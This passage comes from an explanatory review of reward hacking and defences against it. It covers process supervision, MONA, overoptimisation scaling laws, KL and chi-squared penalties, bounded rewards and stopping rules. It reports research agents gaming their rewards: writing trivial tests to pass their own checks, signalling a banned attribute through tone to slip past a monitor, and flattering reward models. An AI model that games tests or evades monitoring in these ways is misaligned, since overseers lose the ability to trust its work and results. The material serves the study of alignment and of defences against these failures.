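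Zhao and colleagues also timed the fade in hindsight, choosing updates 20 to 30 after seeing how training went with the fixed reward. Designers working on a different task would have to choose their own timing, perhaps by watching for step scores that keep rising while the outcome score levels off or more attempts run out of budget.

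## Rewarding steps by an overseer's judgement instead of by results

In most of the experiments so far, designers used step scores to help an agent get a better result. Some researchers think that training on results is the source of exploits, because the agent learns whatever makes the measured result high. They would instead reward a step when an overseer, either a person or a model standing in for one, judges it sound.

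Stuhlmüller and Byun (2022) made this case in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay for Ought, which was building the AI research assistant Elicit.

### The argument for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun compare two ways to build a business adviser. In the outcome-based version, designers train a network on later profits, so it learns to make decisions that look good in hindsight. In the process-based version, they train it to imitate decisions that look good beforehand to a supervisor, who has AI tools for evaluating each one. People already trust some things on this basis. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed.

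One reason to reward process is that the results of a thirty-year forecast or a government policy take too long to arrive for designers to train on them. The other reason is safety. A measure of results can't fully separate what is good from what merely seems good, and Stuhlmüller and Byun expect more capable systems to raise the measure by whatever route is easiest, including tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions. People may be able to avoid this if they understand what each part of a system does and why it should do it well, an approach Stuhlmüller and Byun call "safety by construction".

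Stuhlmüller and Byun admit that designers could almost always improve a system's score on any single measure by training the whole system on that measure. Such training makes the parts lose the separate roles that made them understandable, as happened in computer vision and language processing. They hoped that a process-based system could protect itself by rejecting changes that blur those roles. A reader of their essay asked why the people maintaining the system would keep such a rule under strong pressure to improve results. DeepSeek's later success with R1-Zero, which it trained without scoring the reasoning, is the kind of result that creates this pressure.

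### Right answers from wrong reasoning

In an early DeepMind experiment, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found a difference between the two kinds of feedback that would not have been visible from final answers alone. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on grade-school problems. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem and chose among them by majority vote or with a reward model. The researchers counted wrong final answers, then had people check the reasoning behind the correct answers.

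| What the model learned from | How it chose a solution | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Scores from an outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
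| Human solutions, then scores from a PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the two models gave almost the same number of wrong answers, but the one that had learned only from final answers reached right answers by flawed reasoning much more often. Someone checking only the answers would have missed this difference.

The model in the fifth row complicates the case for process supervision. Its reward came from a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right, yet little of its reasoning was flawed. Uesato and colleagues found that the reward model's predictions agreed more closely with human verdicts on the steps than with the final-answer labels it had learned from. Sound reasoning may be the easiest sign of a right answer to learn in short arithmetic problems. The researchers warn that the effect may be specific to this dataset. The reasoning figures are also noisy.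 The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if both raters had to find a mistake and rises to 22.8% if only one did.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, compared the two kinds of feedback for training a reward model. They labelled identical sets of solutions to MATH problems by judging each step, judging the whole solution, or checking the final answer. Judging each step produced the best reward model at every amount of data. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) puts the gain from process supervision in this work at about 8%. But Lightman and colleagues used their reward models to choose among finished solutions, so their result doesn't show what happens when an agent trains against such a model.

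Step labels may also matter less for efficient learning than these results suggest. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the training data cover the possible solutions well enough, learning from outcomes is at most polynomially harder as tasks get longer. For example, the data needed might grow with the square of the number of steps, but wouldn't double with each added step. This weakens the efficiency argument for step labels but not the safety argument, because an agent that learns efficiently from a flawed measure of results will also learn to exploit its flaws efficiently.

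### How MONA assigns credit

An agent whose steps are judged by an overseer can still learn to pursue results if training credits each step with everything that follows. In *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) proposed changing how training assigns credit.

The Google DeepMind researchers distinguish exploits by the number of steps they need. In a single-step exploit, one bad action earns a high reward. A multi-step exploit needs at least two steps, none of which is enough by itself, such as covering a camera and then doing something the camera would have recorded. An overseer may see nothing wrong with the first step, even though it can make later checks unreliable.

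MONA keeps the later payoff out of the credit given to the step that prepared it. The table shows the credit that action *a*ᵢ in state *s*ᵢ receives under each method.

| Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|
| *r*(*s*ᵢ,*a*ᵢ) + γ*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₁,*a*ᵢ₊₁) + γ²*r*(*s*ᵢ₊₂,*a*ᵢ₊₂) + … | *r*(*s*ᵢ,*a*ᵢ) + approval(*s*ᵢ,*a*ᵢ) |

Approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful an action will be for the rest of the task, made without seeing what the action leads to. To train a policy this way, designers collect whole attempts as usual, split them into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and run an ordinary policy-gradient update. The agent can still learn a long plan, but only if the overseer understands why each step is useful.

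Suppose an agent writes tests for a program, then writes the program and earns a reward equal to the share of its own tests that pass. It passes 60% of the tests if they are thorough and all of them if they are trivial. The overseer checks only that the tests are correct, and gives either set a reward of 0.1. Ordinary training adds the later reward to this, so without discounting it credits the thorough tests with 0.7 and the trivial ones with 1.1, and the agent learns to write trivial tests. MONA credits either set with only the overseer's 0.1, so the agent has no reason to switch to trivial tests.

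Approval is a form of reward shaping, but it lacks the guarantee of potential-based shaping because MONA cuts off the later losses that would cancel early gains. The overseer's opinion therefore determines which long-term plans the agent learns. Farquhar and colleagues prove that the agent can still do at least as well as an expert if approval equals the return that expert could expect after the action. If the expert's policy is the best possible, the agent's policy will be too.

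### Tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training in three settings, using the same rewards for both methods. In the first two settings, the agent was the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash, and each episode had two steps.

In the coding experiment, the agent wrote ten tests for a Python problem, then a solution. A second copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. The agent also earned reward for the share of its own tests that its solution passed, with a small penalty for long code. The reward for the solution counted ten times as much as the reward for the tests. There were 649 training problems, and the researchers ran each method ten times. They told the model it was a bad programmer because it was otherwise too good at such problems to have much left to learn.

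After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing the same trivial test ten times. Asked to sort a list, it tested only the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, which is already sorted, and its solution returned the list unchanged. Later it learned to return a constant. The MONA agent sorted the list, and although it earned less training reward than the ordinary agent, it did better on separate, high-quality tests. The overseer's approval hadn't rewarded good test coverage, so MONA seems to have worked here by preserving the model's existing tendency to write reasonable tests.

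In the loan experiment, the agent had to summarise an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The researchers built the data so that the "correct" decision was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones, but it matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

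The MONA agent scored about 0.4 and the ordinary agent scored higher, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise in either agent's summaries. The ordinary agent had learned to signal nationality through tone. For an English applicant, it might describe the same finances more doubtfully or dwell on missing information. When the researchers swapped only the nationality in the application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and the MONA agent's hardly changed.

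The monitor didn't cause the agent to hide the information. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so mentioning nationality earned a reward, but the ordinary agent still used tone. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, was a grid of 16 squares with two boxes and a hole. Each box in the hole earned 1 point, and each step subtracted 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in, so the agent was supposed to deliver only one. But the agent could push a box in front of the camera and then deliver both. If the intended route takes 8 steps and the exploit takes 20, the exploit earns 1.80 points instead of 0.92.

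The researchers calculated MONA's approval from a policy that delivers one box and stops. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) works out the final rates from the researchers' published PPO training data. The ordinary agent used the exploit 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time. The MONA agent behaved as intended 99.9% of the time and never used the exploit. MONA also removed the exploit from an agent that started out always using it.

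### Approval that depends on results

Approval protects against multi-step exploits only if it isn't derived from the results. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tested a shortcut in which a frozen copy of the model made the decision and its score served as approval for the summary. The agent learned to sway the frozen model through tone, and the exploit returned.

Asking a better forecaster can cause the same problem. If the overseer sets up a prediction market on how well each application will score, traders may spot the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score. The overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it would score well.

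This rules out many automatic process rewards, such as the one by Singh, Chen and colleagues, which is based on repeated completions of a partial solution. Such a reward scores a step by what it leads to, whether or not anyone understands why the step works. That may be harmless for school mathematics with exact answers, but for a loan decision it brings back the incentive MONA is meant to remove.

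### Fooling the overseer in one step

MONA doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step. In the coding task, the agent could read its tests and, in one step, write a program that recognises each input and returns the listed output. This earns full reward under MONA. Nor does MONA prevent a chatbot from flattering its user in a single reply. The agent still has an incentive to make an action look more useful than it is, because approval is also a proxy.

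Farquhar and colleagues therefore recommend steps no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. Smaller steps leave less room for a trick, but they also make it harder to see where each step leads. For example, the step scores for Zhao and colleagues' film-editing agent also affected only the turn they belonged to, and the agent often ran out of budget while still looking at footage. To prevent this, an overseer would have had to weigh each look against the turns remaining.

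In Camera Dropbox, the researchers added random errors to the overseer's approval to measure how much the MONA agent's success depends on the overseer's foresight. With larger errors, the agent failed at the task more often. Letting it count the rewards of several future steps could compensate, but too long a horizon brought back the exploit. The horizon could safely be longer when blocking the camera took more boxes. Designers won't know how many steps an unknown exploit needs, so they have to make a cautious guess at the horizon.

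There is little independent evidence on less ideal overseers. Heath replaced the calculated approval with two simple trained classifiers, one predicting intended behaviour and the other predicting the exploit, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. The best run had no exploits, but the agent behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time. It trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and an agent that mostly fails has little opportunity to exploit anything. The classifiers had also learned from examples of the exploit, so the run couldn't test MONA's main claimed benefit, which is preventing exploits that the overseer can't recognise.

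Even a good overseer limits what the agent can learn. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts first took for a blunder and later admired. An overseer judging moves in advance would probably have rejected it. In Go, the final result measures success exactly, so designers lose by restricting the agent to moves people understand. Where the measure is flawed, a plan the overseer doesn't understand might be brilliant or an exploit, and the overseer can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues thought this limit on learning wasn't worth accepting for the systems of January 2025 and recommended monitoring those more closely instead.

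### Why distrust of step scores fits this view

Many of the failures with process reward models came from adding up the step scores, which gave the agent another total to inflate. MONA trains the agent on a separate judgement of each step instead of a total. DeepSeek's decision to abandon process rewards therefore doesn't necessarily show that supervising the process is a mistake.

The padded attempt in the earlier comparison has six steps scoring 0.5 each. If training adds up the scores, the first step gets credit for all 3.0. Under MONA, if each 0.5 is the overseer's approval and there is no other reward, the first step gets 0.5 however many steps follow. The agent learns to write a seventh step only if the overseer rates that step above finishing.

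Farquhar and colleagues also distrust step scores under ordinary training. Their ordinarily trained agents were also rewarded for the first step, and learned to satisfy the overseer in that step while preparing an exploit for the second. A designer can therefore reject summed step scores and still accept MONA.

The choice between MONA and a success-only reward depends on whether steps or results can be judged more reliably. DeepSeek could check final answers by rule but had no dependable judge of steps, so training on results made sense. In the loan task, the measure of results was biased, while an overseer could at least judge whether a summary looked fair. But DeepSeek's worry about trained judges still applies to MONA. An agent that opens with "Thank you" to raise its score from a PRM does so in a single step, so if a trained model supplies MONA's approval, the agent can learn to exploit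 that model too.

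## Limiting how hard a reward is optimised

No rule can check whether a summary is clear or advice is helpful. For such tasks, designers usually show people two answers to the same question, ask which is better, and train a reward model to score the preferred answer higher. Researchers call training against this model reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A reward model can score any answer, so nearly every group of attempts contains differences in score that the policy can learn from. But the scores are reliable only for answers similar to the ones people compared, and training moves the policy away from such answers. The hackability theorem implies that no reward model is safe to optimise without limit unless it ranks policies exactly as people would. Designers therefore try to limit how far they optimise the reward model.

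### Where the true reward peaks

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how far optimisation can go before it does harm. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its scores as the truth. The gold model judged 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these judgements to train smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

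The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For reinforcement learning, the change in gold score fitted the curve

R(*d*) = *d*(α − β ln *d*)

Here *d* is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the starting policy π₀. The KL divergence, measured in nats, is the average of ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) over answers *y* from the trained policy. The constant α sets how much the gold score gains at first, and β sets how quickly the gains shrink.

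The slope of the curve is α − β − β ln *d*, so the gold score peaks at *d* = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at *d* = exp(α/β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the score peaks near *d* = 20 and returns to its starting level near *d* = 55.

| Distance *d* | KL divergence (nats) | Change in gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | +3.0 |
| 10 | 100 | +4.2 |
| 20 | 400 | +5.0 |
| 40 | 1,600 | +3.1 |
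| 55 | 3,025 | −0.1 |

On this curve, stopping too late loses more of the possible gain than stopping too early by the same factor. Stopping at half the best distance gives 85% of the largest possible gain, and stopping at twice the best distance gives 61%, whatever the values of α and β.

Larger proxy reward models had a lower β, and even a small change in β has a large effect. In this example, lowering β from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak from 20 to 55 and raises the best gain from 5.0 to 10.9. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance.

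Random errors alone can't explain the fall in the gold score. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Choosing answers with higher proxy scores then still raises the gold score, on average by half as much as the proxy score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton think the fall happens mainly because the policy starts producing answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

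Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons can move the peak outwards. If designers do this at *k* equally spaced points during optimisation, and α and β stay the same each time, the formula predicts an extra gain of β*d* ln *k*. With β = 0.25, *d* = 20 and four rounds, this adds 6.9 to the original 5.0. The researchers did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

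The gold model also leaves out errors in human judgement. In real training, people may prefer an answer that only looks right, and a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would still reward it.

### Later tests of the curve

Newer methods called direct alignment algorithms train the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits them when GPT-4's preferences replace the gold score. The curve's prediction errors were half those of a simple quadratic. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without a separate reward model to exploit. Correcting for answer length didn't remove it, and may have made it worse.

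The 2022 experiments didn't produce a clear formula for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which true rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the reward model learns from *M* comparisons and the policy may move by at most *K* nats, the average gain in true reward is at most

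σ · √(2 · min{*K*, ln(1 + 2*pM*)})

where *p* is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The comparisons involve at most 2*M* answers, and about 2*pM* of these are relevant. Since the data say nothing about any other answer, the policy can do no better than pick the best of those, however far it moves.

For example, with σ = 1, *p* = 0.01 and 100,000 comparisons, any movement beyond 7.6 nats is wasted, and the gain can't exceed 3.9. Ten times as many comparisons raise the useful distance to 9.9 nats and the largest gain to 4.5. Designers with more data can therefore let the policy move only a little further.

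Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, growth in proportion to √(ln *M*) explained 99.2% of the variation in the best gain, compared with 99.0% for ln *M* and 80.3% for √*M*. The two logarithmic forms fitted this proxy almost equally well, but √(ln *M*) fitted the larger proxies better. The researchers chose among existing answers, or reweighted them, instead of training a policy. Their limits in nats may not carry over to reinforcement learning, which used far more KL divergence in the 2022 experiments than choosing the best of several answers did.

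### Sudden shifts in more capable agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) found that an amount of training that is safe for one agent can be unsafe for a stronger one, without any warning. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated environments and trained agents whose neural networks varied in size by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

| Environment | Proxies tested | Proxies that lowered true reward | Of these, with a sudden shift |
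|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Pandemic restrictions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Riverraid, a video game | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Insulin dosing | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In one traffic task, the agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Agents with smaller networks merged, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with networks above a certain size stopped the car on the slip road and left it there. If ten cars would travel at 20 metres per second after a merge, stopping one so that the other nine can travel at 25 raises the average speed to 22.5, even though the stopped car never arrives.

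Pan and colleagues call such sudden changes phase transitions. The bad strategy appeared only once a network was large enough, so results from the smaller networks would have suggested that the proxy was sound. More training, finer control and better sensors also lowered true reward in some of their tests.

Some drops were gradual. The insulin agent had to keep a patient's blood sugar safe, and larger networks did this better but used more insulin. At the study's prices of $0.32 for a unit of insulin and $1,350 for an emergency visit, one visit costs as much as about 4,200 units. The extra insulin cost more than it saved in emergency visits, so the larger networks were worse for a patient who cares mainly about cost. Whether this counts as reward hacking depends on whose objective was intended.

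Gao, Schulman and Hilton found a different result in their language-model experiments. A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same KL divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and had about the same gap between its proxy and gold scores. They compared only these two sizes. Perhaps both models could already produce the kinds of answers that the proxy scored too highly, whereas only the larger traffic networks could learn to hold the car back.

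### Penalising distance from the starting policy

The usual limit in RLHF is a KL penalty. Training subtracts λ ln(π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)) from the reward for each answer, so an answer costs more the more its probability has risen. If training finds the best policy under this combined reward, each answer's probability is proportional to

π₀(*y*) · exp(*r*(*y*)/λ)

where *r*(*y*) is the reward model's score and λ is the weight of the penalty.

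Suppose ordinary answers score 1, and an exploit that scores 5 initially makes up 0.1% of answers. With a penalty weight of λ = 1, the exploit rises to only about 5% of answers. With λ = 0.5, it rises to 75%. A penalty that seems to work can therefore fail after a modest reduction in its weight, or if the agent finds an exploit that scores twice as far above ordinary answers.

The KL penalty depends only on an answer's score and its starting probability, so it holds back a rare but excellent answer as much as a rare exploit. With λ = 1, an honest answer that deserves its score of 5 would also stay at about 5%. The penalty still helps because the scores are less reliable far from the starting policy.

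In the 2022 experiments, the penalty acted like stopping training early. The gold score levelled off sooner, but at any given distance it was no higher than without a penalty. The proxy score was higher, so the penalty widened the gap between the two. Gao, Schulman and Hilton warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

Stopping early can still be very useful. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), Fu, Zhao and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model and had another language model compare its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. Raising the penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 lowered the proxy score, but the trained model won more of these comparisons.

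### Rare answers with enormous scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) mathematically describes a loophole in the KL penalty. The penalty limits how much more often a policy gives an answer than the reference policy does, but not how high that answer may score. If some answers are mistakenly given enormous scores, the policy can raise its average reward even by giving them very rarely.

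How far the policy must move from the starting policy to do this depends on how quickly high scores become rare under the starting policy. The chance of a score above *t* shrinks at least exponentially as *t* grows in a light-tailed distribution, and more slowly in a heavy-tailed one. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance is 1/*t*², with a light tail, where it is *e*⁻ᵗ. In both rows, the policy uses the exploit just often enough to raise its average reward by 10.

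| Score of the exploit | How often the policy uses it | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 answer in 100 | 0.08 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 1 answer in 100,000 | 0.00015 nats | 10.0 nats |

If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, more extreme exploits incur a smaller penalty, so the policy can gain any amount of reward with almost no penalty. Nearly all its answers stay the same, so they are no more useful than before. If the tail is light, the penalty stays near 10 nats however extreme the exploit is.

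Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, but the scores mostly followed a normal distribution, which has light tails. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. If a policy used the best one in 1% of its answers, its average score would rise by about 0.02 and its KL divergence would be more than 13 nats. This loophole was therefore not a practical danger for those models, though they expect that future sources of reward could have heavy-tailed errors.

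Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good result either. The paper proves that loosening the penalty then increases true reward without limit, but only if true reward has no upper limit and the reward model's errors are independent of it. The researchers doubt that real errors are independent. The 2022 experiments also suggest that they aren't, because the gold score fell when independent light-tailed errors should have let it keep rising.

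### Rewards that level off

Designers can close this loophole by capping the reward, so that no answer has an enormous score. Fu and colleagues recommend a reward that is bounded, rises quickly at first and then levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward, replaces the reward model's score *r* with

1 / (1 + exp(−(*r* − *r*_ref)))

where *r*_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same question, written by the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In the standard mathematical model of comparisons, this number is the reward model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer the new answer to the reference.

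| Score above the reference | New reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.982 |
| 8 | 0.9997 |

The first two points of improvement over the reference add 0.38 to the reward, while going from 4 to 8 adds less than 0.02, so an exploit with an extremely high score gets hardly more reward than a good honest answer. Unlike potential-based shaping, a reward that levels off can change which policy is best, because it favours reliable answers over occasional excellent ones. For example, a policy that always scores 2 above the reference gets a reward of 0.88, while one that scores 0 half the time and 6 half the time gets only 0.75 on average, although its average score is higher.

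Fu and colleagues compared it with seven other remedies, training the same 2-billion-parameter model with PPO. The table shows how often another language model preferred the trained model's answers to the original ones on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of test instructions, after a correction for length.

| Reward | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Unchanged scores | 0.1% |
| Scores cut off outside their usual range | 0.0% |
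| Average of several reward models' parameters | 60.7% |
| Scores rescaled between their running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Preference as Reward | 70.8% |

The 0.1% comes from a model that had already collapsed. The researchers tested each model after a full pass through the training data, and by then the one trained on unchanged scores had been exploiting its reward for some time. Stopping earlier would have produced a much better model. The researchers say their method does little to improve the best version a training run produces, and mainly makes it less important to stop at the right time. They also tried four base models on other data. Two of the three larger ones collapsed under unchanged scores and stayed stable with the new reward, but Qwen3-4B improved steadily with either.

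The effect was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues suggest this is because very large rewards can destabilise a network that predicts returns, and GRPO doesn't have one. GRPO's division by the standard deviation probably matters too, because it can magnify the tiny differences between levelled-off rewards, just as it does with small format rewards.

Levelling off can still help GRPO when an exploit appears alongside good answers. Suppose one of eight answers is an exploit that scores 20 above the reference, one is a good answer that scores 3 above it, and six score the same as the reference. With unchanged scores, the exploit has an advantage of +2.62 and the good answer only +0.02, because the exploit inflates both the mean and the standard deviation. With the new reward, the advantages are +1.84 and +1.61. The update still reinforces the exploit, but it now reinforces the good answer almost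 as strongly.

### Penalising unfamiliar states

A KL penalty on actions can stay small even when the agent ends up in very different places. Suppose a robot meets a fork at the start of a 1,000-step episode. Its starting policy turns right 1% of the time, and the trained policy always turns right but otherwise acts the same. The KL divergence at the fork is 4.6 nats, which averages less than 0.005 per step over the episode. But the robot now spends almost every step in places the starting policy rarely reached, where the reward may be untested.

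*Correlated Proxies* proposes penalising an agent for departing from a chosen base policy in the states it visits and the actions it takes there. The penalty is based on the paper's definition of reward hacking. A proxy is *r*-correlated if its correlation with the true reward is *r* over the states and actions of the base policy, where *r* is above 0. Reward hacking occurs if optimising such a proxy gives a lower true return than the base policy. The definition excludes proxies that were never reasonable, and it doesn't count a policy as reward hacking just because it could have done better.

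A strong positive correlation between a proxy and the true reward at the start of training does not by itself prevent agents from exploiting the proxy. Pan and colleagues found that agents exploited such proxies, and that the correlation usually fell during training but often stayed high.

Suppose both returns are measured in standard deviations of their rewards under the base policy. The paper's bound is then

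gain in true return ≥ (1/*r*) · [gain in proxy return − √(1 − *r*²) · √χ²]

The chi-squared divergence, χ², compares how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. For each state and action, it divides the new policy's frequency by the base policy's, subtracts 1 and squares the result, then averages over the base policy's behaviour. It rises steeply when an agent moves into places the base policy rarely visited. For the robot at the fork, it is 99.

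Suppose *r* is 0.8, so √(1 − *r*²) is 0.6. If training raises the proxy return by 0.9 and χ² is 1, the true return must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6)/0.8, or about 0.38. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.6 and χ² to 9, the bound falls to (1.6 − 1.8)/0.8 = −0.25, and the policy may be worse than the base policy. To keep the bound as high as possible, designers can train on the proxy return minus λ√χ². *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the weight as λ = σ√(1 − *r*²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy, so a less accurate proxy needs a heavier penalty.

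The researchers tested the method on traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and RLHF. In all four, optimising the proxy without a limit gave a lower true reward than the base policy, while penalising changes in the states visited gave a higher one. Penalties on actions alone were hard to tune in some environments, where they either allowed reward hacking or prevented much improvement. The chi-squared penalty was also less sensitive to its weight than a KL penalty on the same state visits.

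To set the weight, designers need to know *r*, so they have to judge a sample of the base policy's behaviour by the true objective. They also need a base policy worth staying close to. A robot that has never stacked a block doesn't have one, so this method suits an agent that already behaves fairly well.

### When to stop training

Designers can also optimise the proxy freely and stop before the true reward starts to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains why the true reward often rises before it falls.

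Suppose a cleaning robot has ten hours to divide between a kitchen and a bedroom. The true reward is 2 for each hour in the kitchen and 1 for each hour in the bedroom, but the proxy reward swaps these values. The robot starts out idle and changes its behaviour in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, adding two hours in the bedroom for every hour in the kitchen. Both rewards rise until all ten hours are used, when the true reward is 13.3 and the proxy is 16.7. From then on, the robot can raise the proxy only by moving hours from the kitchen to the bedroom. Moving them all raises the proxy to 20 but lowers the true reward to 10.

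The same thing can happen with visit counts in general, once the agent reaches a limit of the environment and can only trade one thing for another. The proxy also rises more slowly from then on, which designers can detect. Karwowski and colleagues treat each reward as a direction in the space of visit counts. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy gain per unit of change in the visit counts falls below

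sin θ · (length of the proxy's direction)

For the robot, θ is about 37° and the length is √5, so the threshold is 1.34. The proxy rises at a rate of 2.24 while the robot fills its hours. Once the robot starts moving them, the rate falls to 0.71, which is below the threshold, so the rule stops training at the right moment.

The rule has to be safe for every true reward within the angle θ of the proxy, so it often stops too soon. If only the bedroom mattered, the proxy would still be within θ of the true reward. Stopping when the hours were full would leave the true reward at 6.7, while continuing would have raised it to 10.

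Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated environments with randomly generated rewards. Without the rule, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments. With the rule it never fell, but the agent lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The researchers therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a fall is essential. If designers underestimate θ, they may lose this protection altogether. Designers also have to estimate how often the agent visits each state, which takes a lot of work in large environments.

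For language models, Fu and colleagues offer a simpler signal for when to stop training. With their bounded reward, the model's win rate was still high when the training reward levelled off, so designers can stop around then. This isn't guaranteed to work, and a reward can also level off because the agent has settled on an exploit. Designers who can occasionally measure the true objective on held-out tasks can check for this and continue training while that measure improves.

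## Testing a reward and repairing it

Stopping training early or penalising distance from the starting policy reduces the harm a flawed reward does, but doesn't fix the reward. Designers can find many flaws before training by calculating on paper the return a few imagined behaviours would earn.

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) describe eight checks of this kind and apply them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They studied ten of the publications in detail, and usually had to write to the authors first. Only one of the ten fully described its reward, its discount factor, the conditions that ended an episode and the length of a time step.

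### A crash or a parked car

The most direct way to test a reward is to calculate the return of two behaviours that nearly everyone would rank the same way. The reward fails if the worse behaviour gets the higher return. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that anyone with a stake in the matter would prefer the parked car. Nine of the ten rewards were described in enough detail to calculate both returns, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return.

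Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 3 points for a collision. On a 10-kilometre trip, crashing halfway earns 5 − 3 = 2 points, more than the 0 it earns by staying parked.

If a reward ranks even one pair in the wrong order, it has a fault, though the fault matters much more if people feel strongly about that pair. Getting a few pairs right is only weak evidence that the reward is sound, because by the hackability theorem almost any useful proxy misranks some pair of policies. Designers should therefore focus on pairs where a wrong ranking would cause harm.

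### How much risk a reward accepts

Raising the penalty to 20 points puts the two cars in the right order, because the crash now earns −15. But an agent rarely chooses between a certain crash and staying parked. It chooses whether to drive with some chance of crashing, so Knox and colleagues also calculate how large that chance can be before driving stops being worthwhile. They look for the probability *p* of finishing the trip at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average:

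G(parked) = *p* · G(finished) + (1 − *p*) · G(crashed)

Here G is the return. With the penalty of 20, this gives 0 = 10*p* − 15(1 − *p*), so *p* is 0.6. The agent does best to drive even if four trips in ten end in a crash, or one crash every 20 kilometres.

If each kilometre earns 1 point and staying parked earns nothing, driving and staying parked score the same when the points earned between crashes equal the penalty. That is why the penalty of 20 matches the 20 kilometres. A designer who would accept one crash in 100,000 kilometres therefore needs a penalty of 100,000 points, which few people would guess.

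Knox and colleagues compared the nine published rewards with rough estimates of how often American drivers crash. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old would score higher by driving than by staying parked. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real road safety is the wrong standard for it.

A huge crash penalty could stop a new agent from ever learning to drive. The agent might crash every 2 kilometres at first, and with a penalty of 100,000 per crash it would quickly learn to stay parked. Knox and colleagues say designers can avoid this by starting from a better policy, or by starting with a small penalty and raising it to its full value as the agent improves. The small penalty is only a training aid, and designers still judge the car by the full one.

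### Looking for cheap ways to score

Designers should next look for any loop of actions whose rewards add up to more than zero. If there is one, as there was for the bicycle that rode in circles, the agent may keep repeating it and never finish the task.

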